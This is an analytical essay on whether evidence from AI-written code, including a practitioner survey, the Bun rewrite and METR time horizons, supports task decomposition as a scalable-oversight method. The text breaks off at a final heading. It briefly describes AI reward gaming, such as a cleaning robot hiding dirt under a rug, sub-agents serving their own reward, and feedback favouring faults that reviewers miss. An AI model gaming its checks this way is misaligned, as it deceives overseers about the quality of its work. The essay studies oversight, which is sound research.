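# AI-written code in small pieces as evidence for task decomposition in scalable oversight

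## What is scalable oversight, and why compare it with programming in small pieces?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, whether because they have too little time or because the AI knows more than they do. Most of these methods use task decomposition, which means dividing a task into pieces, having people or machines do or check each piece separately, and combining the results.

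Software engineers have long divided their work in a similar way, and many now hand the pieces to AI tools. Amasanti and Jahić (2025) surveyed 40 practitioners for *The Impact of AI-Generated Solutions on Software Architecture and Productivity* and concluded that AI-written code does little harm in small quantities but gets worse on large problems, so people still have to divide the problems and fit the solutions together. Whether this is practical evidence for task decomposition as a safety method depends on what the practitioners were reporting on and who they were.

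### A program too large to read

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate all of it into another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows running over 11 days. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak, and the finished change added more than a million lines to the project. A person reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 14 working weeks to read a million lines once, and much longer to judge them.

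Sumner, who works for Anthropic, asks how anyone can review such a change and become confident enough to accept it. He read some of the output himself, but for most of it he relied on Bun's existing automatic checks and on separate copies of Claude that looked for faults in each change. There were about a million checks, and they did not depend on the language the program was written in. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the process that produced the code and ran it again instead of correcting the code himself.

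Few teams face a million lines at once, but many have the problem on a smaller scale. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the first figure in particular suits its business.)

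### Two versions of the oversight problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, introduced scalable oversight with the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to reward something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The designers therefore use a signal that is quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug scores well on that signal. In this version of the problem, the overseer can judge the work but doesn't have time to do so often enough.

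Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on ...". The overseer lacks knowledge that the AI has, and spending more time on the task would not make up for it. For example, a patient without medical training may have to decide whether an AI's medical advice is sound.

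Task decomposition may help in both cases, because a piece takes less time to inspect than the whole and may also require less knowledge. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, describe it as the straightforward idea of breaking a task that is beyond human capabilities into simpler tasks that humans can solve. Amodei and colleagues had already discussed a version in which a top-level agent (an AI that acts over many steps) delegates parts of a job to sub-agents, and each level rewards the one below for completing its part. Such delegation can reproduce the oversight problem because, as they noticed, a sub-agent may earn its reward in ways that do not serve the agent above it, much as that agent may fail to serve the people in charge.

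### The vocabulary of software

A snippet is a short stretch of code, such as a function that adds sales tax to a price in an online shop. A module is a larger unit that gathers the code for one job, such as handling payments. An interface defines what one piece of code can rely on another to provide. For example, the payment module can rely on the shopping-basket module to supply a total as a whole number of cents. A test is code that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. One test might check that a basket of €10.00 with 20% tax comes to 1,200 cents.

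The architect is the person or AI that decides how to divide the system and how its parts connect. Integration means combining the finished pieces into a working whole. With AI-written code, this often includes minor chores. Amasanti and Jahić mention renaming variables and adapting interfaces so that the new code fits the old.

Engineers judge the division of a program into modules largely by its cohesion and coupling. Cohesion is how closely a module's contents belong together, so a payment module that also lays out the newsletter has low cohesion. Coupling is how much modules depend on one another. If the payment module reads the basket module's private records instead of going through its interface, the two are tightly coupled, and a change to one can break the other. Engineers aim for high cohesion and low coupling so that they can change one module without first understanding all the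 others. Someone who wants to check one piece of a task without seeing the rest needs low coupling for the same reason.

### The argument in steps

With these terms, the case for treating the programmers' experience as support for scalable oversight runs as follows:

1. AI does small pieces of programming acceptably.
2. AI does large programming problems worse.
3. People can divide a large problem into small pieces and integrate the results.
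4. Therefore, dividing tasks keeps AI work under human supervision.

Steps 1 to 3 follow Amasanti and Jahić closely, but step 4 does not come from them. They study productivity and software architecture, and infer that engineers need architectural skill.

The step from 3 to 4 changes the subject. Steps 1 and 2 are about production quality, meaning how good the AI's output is, but supervision depends on checkability, meaning how reliably an overseer can tell good output from bad. Either property can occur without the other. Checkability includes recognizing good output as well as bad, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault but approve no good work.

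Poor work can be easy to check. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler is 100,000 lines long and can build the core of the Linux operating system, but it fails on the code for one early stage of starting up a PC. Its output for that stage takes up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32, so a person can reject it by comparing two numbers. The programs it compiles also run slowly, which a person can find out by timing them, without reading any of the code.

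Work that looks good can be hard to check. One fault that Sumner reports is in a snippet of about ten lines that tells a software library to close a channel to another program. The library does not finish closing the channel at once, and until it does, it needs the memory that holds the channel's record. But Rust releases that memory automatically as soon as the program leaves that part of the snippet. The library then uses memory that no longer belongs to it, and later releases that memory a second time. Both errors are common causes of crashes. The snippet compiled and, in Sumner's words, "looked plausible". To see the fault, a reader has to know when the library finishes closing the channel, which the snippet does not show.

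A second copy of Claude, shown only the change and told to assume the code was wrong, caught this fault before the code went into Bun. A reader who knew the library could therefore see a fault that was hidden from one who didn't. Production quality depends only on the output, but checkability also depends on who is checking and with what tools, so calling small pieces checkable is incomplete without specifying the checker.

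### Why good output is not enough

A little arithmetic shows how far the two can come apart. If *f* is the share of pieces that are faulty and *d* is the detection rate, the share of faulty pieces that a check catches, then the share of all pieces that are faulty and get through is

*f* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose that in project A, 20 of 100 pieces are faulty and the reviewer catches 19 of them. In project B, only 5 of 100 are faulty, but the faults are subtle and the reviewer catches 1. The AI does much better work in project B, yet 4 faults reach users, compared with 1 in project A. Evidence that AI writes good snippets shows that *f* is low for snippets, but step 4 needs *d* to be high.

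A low enough *f* may make *d* unimportant for a shop's website, but reviewers learn about *f* only through the faults they find, which number *f* × *d*. In the example, they find 19 faults in project A and 1 in project B, so project B looks 19 times better when it is really 4 times better. Practitioners' opinions of AI-written code have the same problem. Somebody who calls a snippet acceptable has either received a sound snippet or missed what was wrong with it, and the survey answer is the same in both cases. Step 1 therefore already relies on some of the checkability that the argument was supposed to establish.

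Missed faults do more harm if people's approval also serves to train the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how feedback becomes unreliable once models begin to surpass the people supervising them, and can then reward behaviour that only appears correct. A low detection rate would then let faults through and also cause training to favour the kind of fault that reviewers miss.

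Code quality and ease of checking overlap. Amasanti and Jahić count understandability and clear structure as part of software quality, and both make code easier to review. This gives some reason to expect small, tidy snippets to be easier to check as well as better made. That expectation still needs to be tested, because the channel-closing snippet was also small and tidy.

The argument lacks a premise about judging. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) supplies one: decomposition is useful as long as people find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the main task. The paper leaves open how far this holds for the research tasks it discusses. Shen and colleagues list a related belief, that evaluating work is always easier than producing it, among the assumptions of scalable oversight that may fail.

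The difference also affects where an architect should stop dividing a task. Amasanti and Jahić say that engineers must break problems down "to the level that AI can handle", which is a rule about what AI can produce. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which a task may be delegated only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and a piece that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify must be divided again. An AI may well handle a piece that its overseer cannot verify, and as AI becomes more capable, the first rule permits larger pieces whether or not anybody can check them.

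### Overseers who could do the work themselves

A second gap would remain even if small pieces of code turned out to be easy to check, because the people who supervise AI programmers are often good programmers. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year, without AI. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old code should map onto the new language. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed experienced developers using coding agents and, drawing partly on earlier studies, concludes that even loosely supervised AI programming demands expertise. Amasanti and Jahić expect that junior architects would struggle to tell whether an AI's design is adequate.

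Scalable oversight is meant for harder cases. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the tasks that require it as ones on which humans struggle to evaluate performance. Bowman and colleagues built this condition into their experimental design, which they call sandwiching. They choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge how well they did only afterwards.

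Bowman and colleagues' own trial was a simplified version that used answer keys in place of experts. Two groups of five participants each answered a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of a fallible AI assistant. In each group, one person did far better than the rest without help, scoring 84% against 57% for the others on specialised exam questions, and 89% against 49% on timed questions about a long story. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results because the method is meant for people who cannot already do the task. An architect who could have written the code unaided resembles these two participants.

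How much this matters depends on the version of the problem. The overseer in Amodei and colleagues' example has the skill but lacks the time, so an experienced architect facing a million lines of code is a fair model. Bowman and colleagues' overseer is more like a user who practises vibe coding. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this as judging an AI-built program by how it behaves, with little direct examination of its source code. Non-programmers can judge the program only in this way.

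Professionals may be moving in the same direction. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Those engineers could presumably still write any single function themselves, but they may find it harder to judge how it fits with everything else, which is the part of the job that Amasanti and Jahić assign to people.

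## What did the 2024 survey find about small and large pieces of AI-written code?

In the pilot for Amasanti and Jahić's study, a junior engineer built the video game Tetris with and without AI. One conclusion was that AI writes small pieces of code well and large ones badly. Amasanti and Jahić then turned the pilot's conclusions into a questionnaire, which 40 practitioners answered in November 2024. The survey therefore shows how many practitioners agreed with this idea when they read it, but not how many would have raised it themselves.

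### The Tetris pilot

An experienced software professional set the requirements for the six-week pilot. The engineer spent three weeks trying out AI tools and another three building three versions of the game. The engineer wrote one version without AI and another with ChatGPT and GPT Pilot, a command-line tool that plans and writes code. For the last, the engineer gave several ChatGPT conversations the roles of a software team (project manager, requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester) and copied text between them by hand. Both AI versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o models from mid-2024.

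AI made the engineer up to 35% more productive, mostly at the start. As the code grew, the tools introduced more bugs and slowed down, taking up to ten minutes on a single request. Fixing bugs and integrating code by hand was often quicker. Amasanti and Jahić judged the small snippets to be about as well structured as human code, with high cohesion and low coupling. They found the large pieces illogically organised, which made them hard to understand, maintain and extend.

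The pilot gives little basis for generalising. One person built the same game three times over the same three weeks, so lessons from one version could have helped with the others. The paper reports no measurements of cohesion or coupling, although the code for all three versions is public. Tetris is also small by professional standards, and a piece that counted as large in the pilot might be a single module in a commercial system.

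### Who answered

Amasanti and Jahić looked for professionals who already used AI tools by inviting people from their own network and sharing the questionnaire on LinkedIn. Of the 40 who answered, 37 worked in Europe and 24 had more than six years of experience. The respondents were 24 developers, nine team leads, four architects, two project managers and one researcher. Thirty-two used ChatGPT and 21 used Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant.

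People who already use AI tools and know researchers working on them probably view the tools more favorably than practitioners in general. The sample did not include people who had tried AI and stopped using it.

Recruiting through LinkedIn can also bring in rushed or chatbot-written responses, as a later survey shows. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) recruited users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and received 492 submissions. They kept 124 and excluded the rest mostly because respondents had finished a questionnaire designed to take 20 to 30 minutes in less than 13. One excluded answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot had written it. Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a valid response, which may have attracted such entries. Amasanti and Jahić mention neither a payment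 nor any screening, so their sample may have had less of this problem, but readers cannot tell.

### What the respondents agreed with

The questionnaire was mostly statements that respondents rated from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table shortens six of these statements and combines the two levels of agreement and the two of disagreement.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Not applicable |
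|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best way to gain productivity from AI is to break a problem into small chunks | 37 | 3 | 0 | – |
| AI-written snippets are about as maintainable as human-written code | 25 | 11 | 4 | – |
| When AI writes large portions of code at once, their organisation can be significantly worse than in human-written code | 17 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Productivity gains shrink as code grows, because AI is more likely to break existing code | 27 | 10 | 3 | – |
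| AI-written code rarely works first time, and needs more fixing as problems grow | 26 | 8 | 6 | – |
| AI-written code takes significant effort to integrate | 11 | 16 | 13 | – |

Respondents agreed almost unanimously about small chunks, but their answer concerns productivity. Practitioners may prefer small requests because they are easier to describe, get answered sooner, or produce results that are easier to check. Only the last reason would be relevant to oversight, and the questionnaire did not ask for reasons.

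The claim that quality falls on large pieces has much weaker support. Seventeen people agreed with it, fewer than half of the sample. The statement that the organisation of large AI-written code "can be of a significantly lesser quality" is also easy to accept, since somebody who had seen this happen once could agree.

Few of the respondents seem to have regularly used AI to write large pieces of code. When Amasanti and Jahić asked what they used AI for, 38 said small snippets and only eight said large parts of applications. Yet 32 people rated the statement about large portions of code, so at least 24 of them, including at least nine of the 17 who agreed with it, had not listed generating large parts of applications among their uses. Some may have tried it, disliked the result and stopped, which would support the finding. Others may have been thinking of a few functions or classes, which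 the statement also covers. But some may have been repeating what they had heard.

The numbers are also small. Seventeen is 53% of the 32 who gave a rating. Even if those 32 were a random sample, the share among practitioners in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 69%.

Another difficulty is that the contrast between small and large pieces rests on two separate questions. The view that Amasanti and Jahić report combines two beliefs, that snippets match human code and that large portions fall short of it. Since 25 people agreed with one statement and 17 with the other, the totals show only that at least two people agreed with both. The real number is probably a good deal higher, but the paper does not report it, although the raw answers are public.

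### The wording of the statements

All six statements repeat or closely follow Amasanti and Jahić's conclusions from the Tetris pilot, except that the pilot had found integration laborious only in some cases. The questionnaire included no opposing statements, such as that AI organises large programs as well as people do. Since people tend to agree with statements put to them, this probably raised the level of agreement. That tendency cannot explain all the answers, because 13 respondents rejected the statement about integration, and another 13 rejected the statement that AI-written code is almost always syntactically correct (free of errors of grammar that stop a program from running). Amasanti and Jahić still list syntactic correctness among their conclusions, based on the 21 respondents who agreed.

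Some of the survey's statements combine several claims. To agree fully with the one about existing code, a respondent has to believe that productivity gains shrink as code grows, that AI breaks more existing code as this happens, and that the breakage explains the shrinking. A respondent who believed only the second claim would probably still have ticked "agree". The question about productivity had a different flaw. It gave the pilot's 35%, which came from a single engineer, as a reference figure, and respondents tend to answer close to a figure they are given. Fourteen people put their own gain at around 35%, 18 put it higher, and eight put it lower or at zero.

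The same statement about existing code groups "code size and code complexity" together. The difference matters for task decomposition because dividing a task makes the pieces smaller but not necessarily simpler. The channel-closing snippet in Bun, for example, was short but hard to judge. Dividing large problems should help if AI does badly on them because they are long, but if it does badly because some part is hard, that part will still be in one of the pieces.

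### What the authors inferred about architects

None of the published questions covered who should divide a problem or whether teams need architects to do it. Amasanti and Jahić themselves inferred that people must both divide the problem and integrate the pieces.

The part about dividing follows fairly naturally from the answers, since 37 people said they got the most from AI by breaking problems up, and someone has to do that. It is less clear whether it must be a person. ChatGPT drew up the basic architecture for one version of the Tetris game, and Amasanti and Jahić conclude, with reservations, that AI tools can suggest adequate designs. The survey also did not compare solving the same large problem whole and in pieces. Respondents gave their impressions of both ways of working, but they may well have used them on different problems.

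The claim about integration has less support. More respondents disagreed than agreed that integration takes significant effort. This may be because nearly all of them worked with snippets, which are easy to fit in. Integration could still be hard for someone who combines hundreds of AI-written pieces, but the survey offers little evidence about that, and only four respondents were architects.

### What self-reports leave out

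The survey's answers are all respondents' impressions, which can be wrong even about whether AI tools save time. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer to complete their tasks. Code quality is harder to judge than time, because a fault may go unnoticed for months.

Amasanti and Jahić did not measure how well people catch errors, which is the bigger gap for oversight. Nobody in the study reviewed code with known faults, so it gives no detection rate for small or large pieces. The closest evidence is in the written comments, where some respondents complained that AI writes tests that the existing code will pass, without basing them on what the program is supposed to do. A reviewer who relies on such tests would approve faulty code with more confidence. The complaint applies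 to snippets as much as to whole applications.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, give further reason to doubt that ratings of code quality reflect an ability to judge it. In February 2026 they surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, and so judge AI-written software mainly by running it. A third had no training in programming, a third were novices and a third were professionals, but the three groups gave similar ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, every group's median answer was 4 for the statement that AI-written code is sometimes well structured and clean, and 3 for the statement that it is hard to maintain or extend.

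The groups differed in their ability to debug the code. The median non-developer agreed (4) that they sometimes give up on debugging because they cannot understand what the AI wrote, while the median professional disagreed (2). Yet people who could not read the code rated it much as professionals did. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that all three groups may have picked up the same general talk about AI's limitations. The same could be true of practitioners in 2024 who rated large pieces of AI-written code, though they rarely asked for any.

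### Do later surveys ask about size?

Most later surveys are larger than Amasanti and Jahić's, but they ask about AI-written code in general. A typical question is "how has AI impacted the quality of your code at work?", from *Survey Questions* by DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations deliver software. Developers who use AI for snippets would answer on the same scale as those who use it for whole applications.

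Answers to such general questions lean positive. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 48.4% of respondents said that AI tools had raised the quality of their code, and 9.7% said the tools had lowered it. Responses were less positive about agents in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), where 37.5% of those who answered agreed that agents had improved their code and 30.2% disagreed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, however, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. This decline could come from a few large AI-written additions or from many small ones that each looked fine, and the survey did not separate the two.

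When surveys cover size, it is often the size of the existing codebase. The 405 responses in *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) came from users of Claude Code, and 73.3% of the feedback on how well it understood large codebases was positive, though respondents complained of inconsistent results on complex tasks in them. But an agent may change three lines of a huge program or write a small program from scratch, so these answers are weak evidence of how quality varies with the length of what the AI writes. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because the researchers sent six questionnaires to 500 people. If everyone received all six, about one in seven came back, and some people may have answered several times.

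Other surveys divide tasks by type or difficulty. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises an earlier survey of 207 developers, who rated ChatGPT highly for explaining and commenting code and poorly for critical work such as fixing bugs and security. Stack Overflow asked how well AI tools handle complex tasks and received about 33,000 answers. About 30% of respondents rated the tools good or very good, and 40% rated them bad or very bad. The commentary published with the results gives 29% as the share of professionals who think AI struggles with complex tasks, but this appears to be a mistake, because 29% of professionals rated it well and 41% rated it badly. Stack Overflow's sample is far bigger than Amasanti and Jahić's, but it is not random either. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to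 see the survey.

The six statements about code quality in Fawzy and colleagues' questionnaire don't mention how much code the AI wrote either. They cover flaws, fragility, maintainability, readiness for production, cleanness and misleading appearances. The statements came from the same team's review of blog posts, articles and forum discussions, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025). In that review, 68% of the comments on quality described AI-written code as fast to produce but flawed. Some of the people behind those sources had abandoned projects when the code became too complex or buggy to fix, which is consistent with the idea that larger projects go worse.

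The best later evidence on size comes from *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Researchers asked 99 experienced developers open questions about which tasks suited agents, then sorted the answers, so developers who mentioned size did so unprompted. In all, 33 responses described small, simple or straightforward tasks as suitable, and one described them as unsuitable. For tasks that were big but not necessarily complex, one response was favourable and seven were unfavourable. For tasks that were complex but not necessarily big, three were favourable and 16 were unfavourable.

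These answers support Amasanti and Jahić's general picture, and they come from enthusiasts, whom the researchers had sought out on GitHub. They also suggest that difficulty may be at least as much of a problem for agents as size. But only a few people mentioned size on its own, and the category for small tasks includes simple ones, so the answers don't fully separate size from difficulty. Respondents were also judging whether agents suit a task, which depends on speed and convenience as well as the quality of the code.

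The same researchers also watched 13 developers at work, and these developers did keep the pieces small. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the median across all 13 was 1.8 steps per request. The researchers describe this as a way of keeping control, which is closer to an oversight motive than anything in the 2024 survey. In the second half of 2025, however, one survey respondent wrote that tasks had needed to be fairly small to get good output a few months earlier, but that newer models were "surprisingly good at developing even larger tasks".

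Practice has changed further since then. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. JetBrains did not ask how good that code was or how large the pieces were, and code that an agent wrote entirely may still have come in small steps. Even so, while eight practitioners reported generating large pieces in the 2024 survey, far more could probably now answer Amasanti and Jahić's question about them from experience.

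## Does the quality of AI-written code still fall as tasks grow, and would splitting them help?

Practitioners who answered the 2024 survey were judging tools from the time of GPT-4o. Newer models can finish much longer programming tasks, but they still fail more often as tasks get longer. Splitting a long task does not necessarily make failure less likely, because sixteen short pieces may together contain as many chances to go wrong as the whole task.

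### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. It is not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

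Horizons have grown quickly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, quotes a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three months after the survey. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the limit on task length has risen roughly fortyfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and probably more since the survey's tools.

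The quality of AI-written code still falls as tasks grow, but the decline now begins at longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, but 15 minutes when the required success rate was 80%. Success also varies greatly among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

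The horizons are uncertain, especially the long ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The growth rate hardly changed, but a systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

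METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

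Everyday work also seems harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

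A time horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how much code they require. A programmer can spend a day finding a bug and then change three lines, so the growth in horizons does not directly answer the survey question about large portions of code.

### Working code and well-designed code

METR's automatic scoring mostly measures whether the code works. When METR's researchers instead judged the work as a whole, performance was substantially lower. An AI tool may therefore be able to write large programs that work but still design them badly.

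*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on building 20 complete projects from their requirements, and judged the results with automatic tests and AI-assisted code review. The overall acceptance rate was 27.38%. The agents handled basic functions and data structures but struggled with complex system design, efficient algorithms and managing resources. Every task was a whole project, so the benchmark does not show how quality changes with size. The results also date from February 2026, several generations of models ago.

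*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, April 2026) separates the two outcomes more clearly. One of the researchers built ten applications with Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, without writing any code by hand. The applications, which included an online shop, a blog and a vocabulary trainer, averaged 16,965 lines of code. Two of the researchers then tested every listed requirement and found that the applications met 91% on average.

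The design was less satisfactory. The researchers checked it with CodeScene and SonarQube, which search code for signs of poor design without running it. CodeScene reported 1,305 problems. SonarQube reported 3,193, not counting 1,612 false alarms that the researchers removed. In the vocabulary trainer, for example, Cursor wrote separate functions to generate easy, medium and hard quizzes, and three more to generate the answer options. The six functions contain about 150 duplicated lines and 30 unique ones. A learner wouldn't notice the duplication, but a programmer would have to fix any bug in the shared logic in three places.

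Kashif and colleagues also list the size and the problems of each application, so it is possible to see whether the larger ones did worse:

| | Seven smaller applications | Three largest applications |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,594 to 15,312 | 26,798 to 28,505 |
| Average share of requirements met | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| CodeScene problems per 1,000 lines | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| SonarQube problems per 1,000 lines | 25.1 | 12.2 |

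Neither outcome got worse with size within this range. The lower SonarQube figure for the large applications may be due only to the technologies they used, because 1,900 of the 3,193 problems were specific to a technology. Both tools also check mainly single functions and files, so they could miss that the whole system is poorly divided. The counts are not evidence that Cursor designs worse than people do, because there are no comparable human-written applications.

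Quality may have held steady because the researchers divided the work. Cursor drafted a list of features, a researcher corrected it, and Cursor then built one feature at a time, with a manual test after each. In a pilot without this procedure, the researchers gave Cursor eight project descriptions, and as the projects grew, they either failed to run or contained serious logical errors. Splitting the work could explain the improvement, but so could the planning, testing and constant human feedback that the new procedure also added.

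Some earlier studies that Kashif and colleagues summarise also found different results for bugs and for code structure. One compared AI-written and human-written Python solutions and found that the AI's generally had fewer bugs. On more complex tasks, however, some of the AI's solutions had structural problems that the human ones lacked.

Reviews of the research add little about task size. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) draws on 24 studies and names prompt design, task specification and developer expertise as key influences. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 papers from 2020 to 2024 and criticizes existing evidence for often covering only isolated tasks.

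### The half-life model

If an AI model can do an eight-hour task, it may seem strange that it cannot do a 16-hour one, which could be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation in 2025: a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life. If *h* is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

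*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a half-life of eight hours, a model completes an eight-hour task 50% of the time and a 16-hour task 25% of the time. If an architect divides the 16-hour task into sixteen one-hour pieces, the model gets each piece right 91.7% of the time. The whole works only if every piece is right, and the chance of that is 0.917^16, which is still 25%. Any other division gives the same result because the lengths of the pieces always add up to 16 hours, so under the half-life assumption, splitting alone doesn't improve the chance of success.

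The result depends on the assumptions that the hazard is constant and that errors are independent. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute after getting this far, and independence means that a fault in one piece doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. The result also depends on the assumptions that splitting and recombining the work adds no new faults, and that the model cannot fix an early mistake later.

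Ord found that the half-life model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25. In February 2026, however, he withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve with an additional number *k*. It can be written as

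*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model and mostly around 0.6, so AI models do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and better on long ones.

### When does splitting alone help?

Splitting alone helps if the product of the pieces' success rates is higher than *S* for the whole task, and hurts if it is lower. The value of *k* makes a large difference to the example with a half-life of eight hours:

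| | One 16-hour task | Each one-hour piece | All sixteen pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | 35% | 82% | 4% |
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 25% | 91.7% | 25% |
| Rising hazard (*k* = 1.5) | 14% | 97% | 61% |

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the model is most likely to make a mistake early, perhaps because that is when it is most likely to misinterpret the task. Splitting the task into sixteen pieces then makes the model go through that early stage sixteen times. If the hazard rises instead, splitting helps because each piece ends before the later stages, where the model makes the most mistakes.

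Splitting alone would be a very bad idea if Hamilton's figure of 0.6 described what happens within a task, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve cannot establish this, because its short and long tasks are different tasks. If a model had a half-life of 100 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest, it would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of eight-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The hazard would seem to fall steeply, but it would be constant within each task, so splitting a task would change nothing. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large.

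A better test compares the same steps in a short task and a long one. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of simple arithmetic steps, each multiplying the previous result by one number and adding another, with both numbers taken from lists in the prompt. The short task had 24 steps, which were also the first half of the 48-step long task. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with tasks twice as long.

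Most of the drop on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, and the error rate returned to the level of a short task. In this case, splitting made each step more reliable. But the new task needed a correct starting value, and in practice somebody would have to check the first half to get one. The sums are also far simpler than programming, so it is unclear whether agents working on real code would benefit as much.

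Splitting tasks into very small pieces may not improve the code. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises steadily beyond that. If a model succeeds at 90% of tasks throughout this range, splitting a 30-minute task into ten three-minute pieces would lower its chance of getting everything right from 90% to 35%. Pieces cut from one task may be easier than METR's separate short tasks, but an architect who cuts pieces shorter than half an hour probably needs a reason other than code quality, such as making the pieces easier to check.

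### What a check adds

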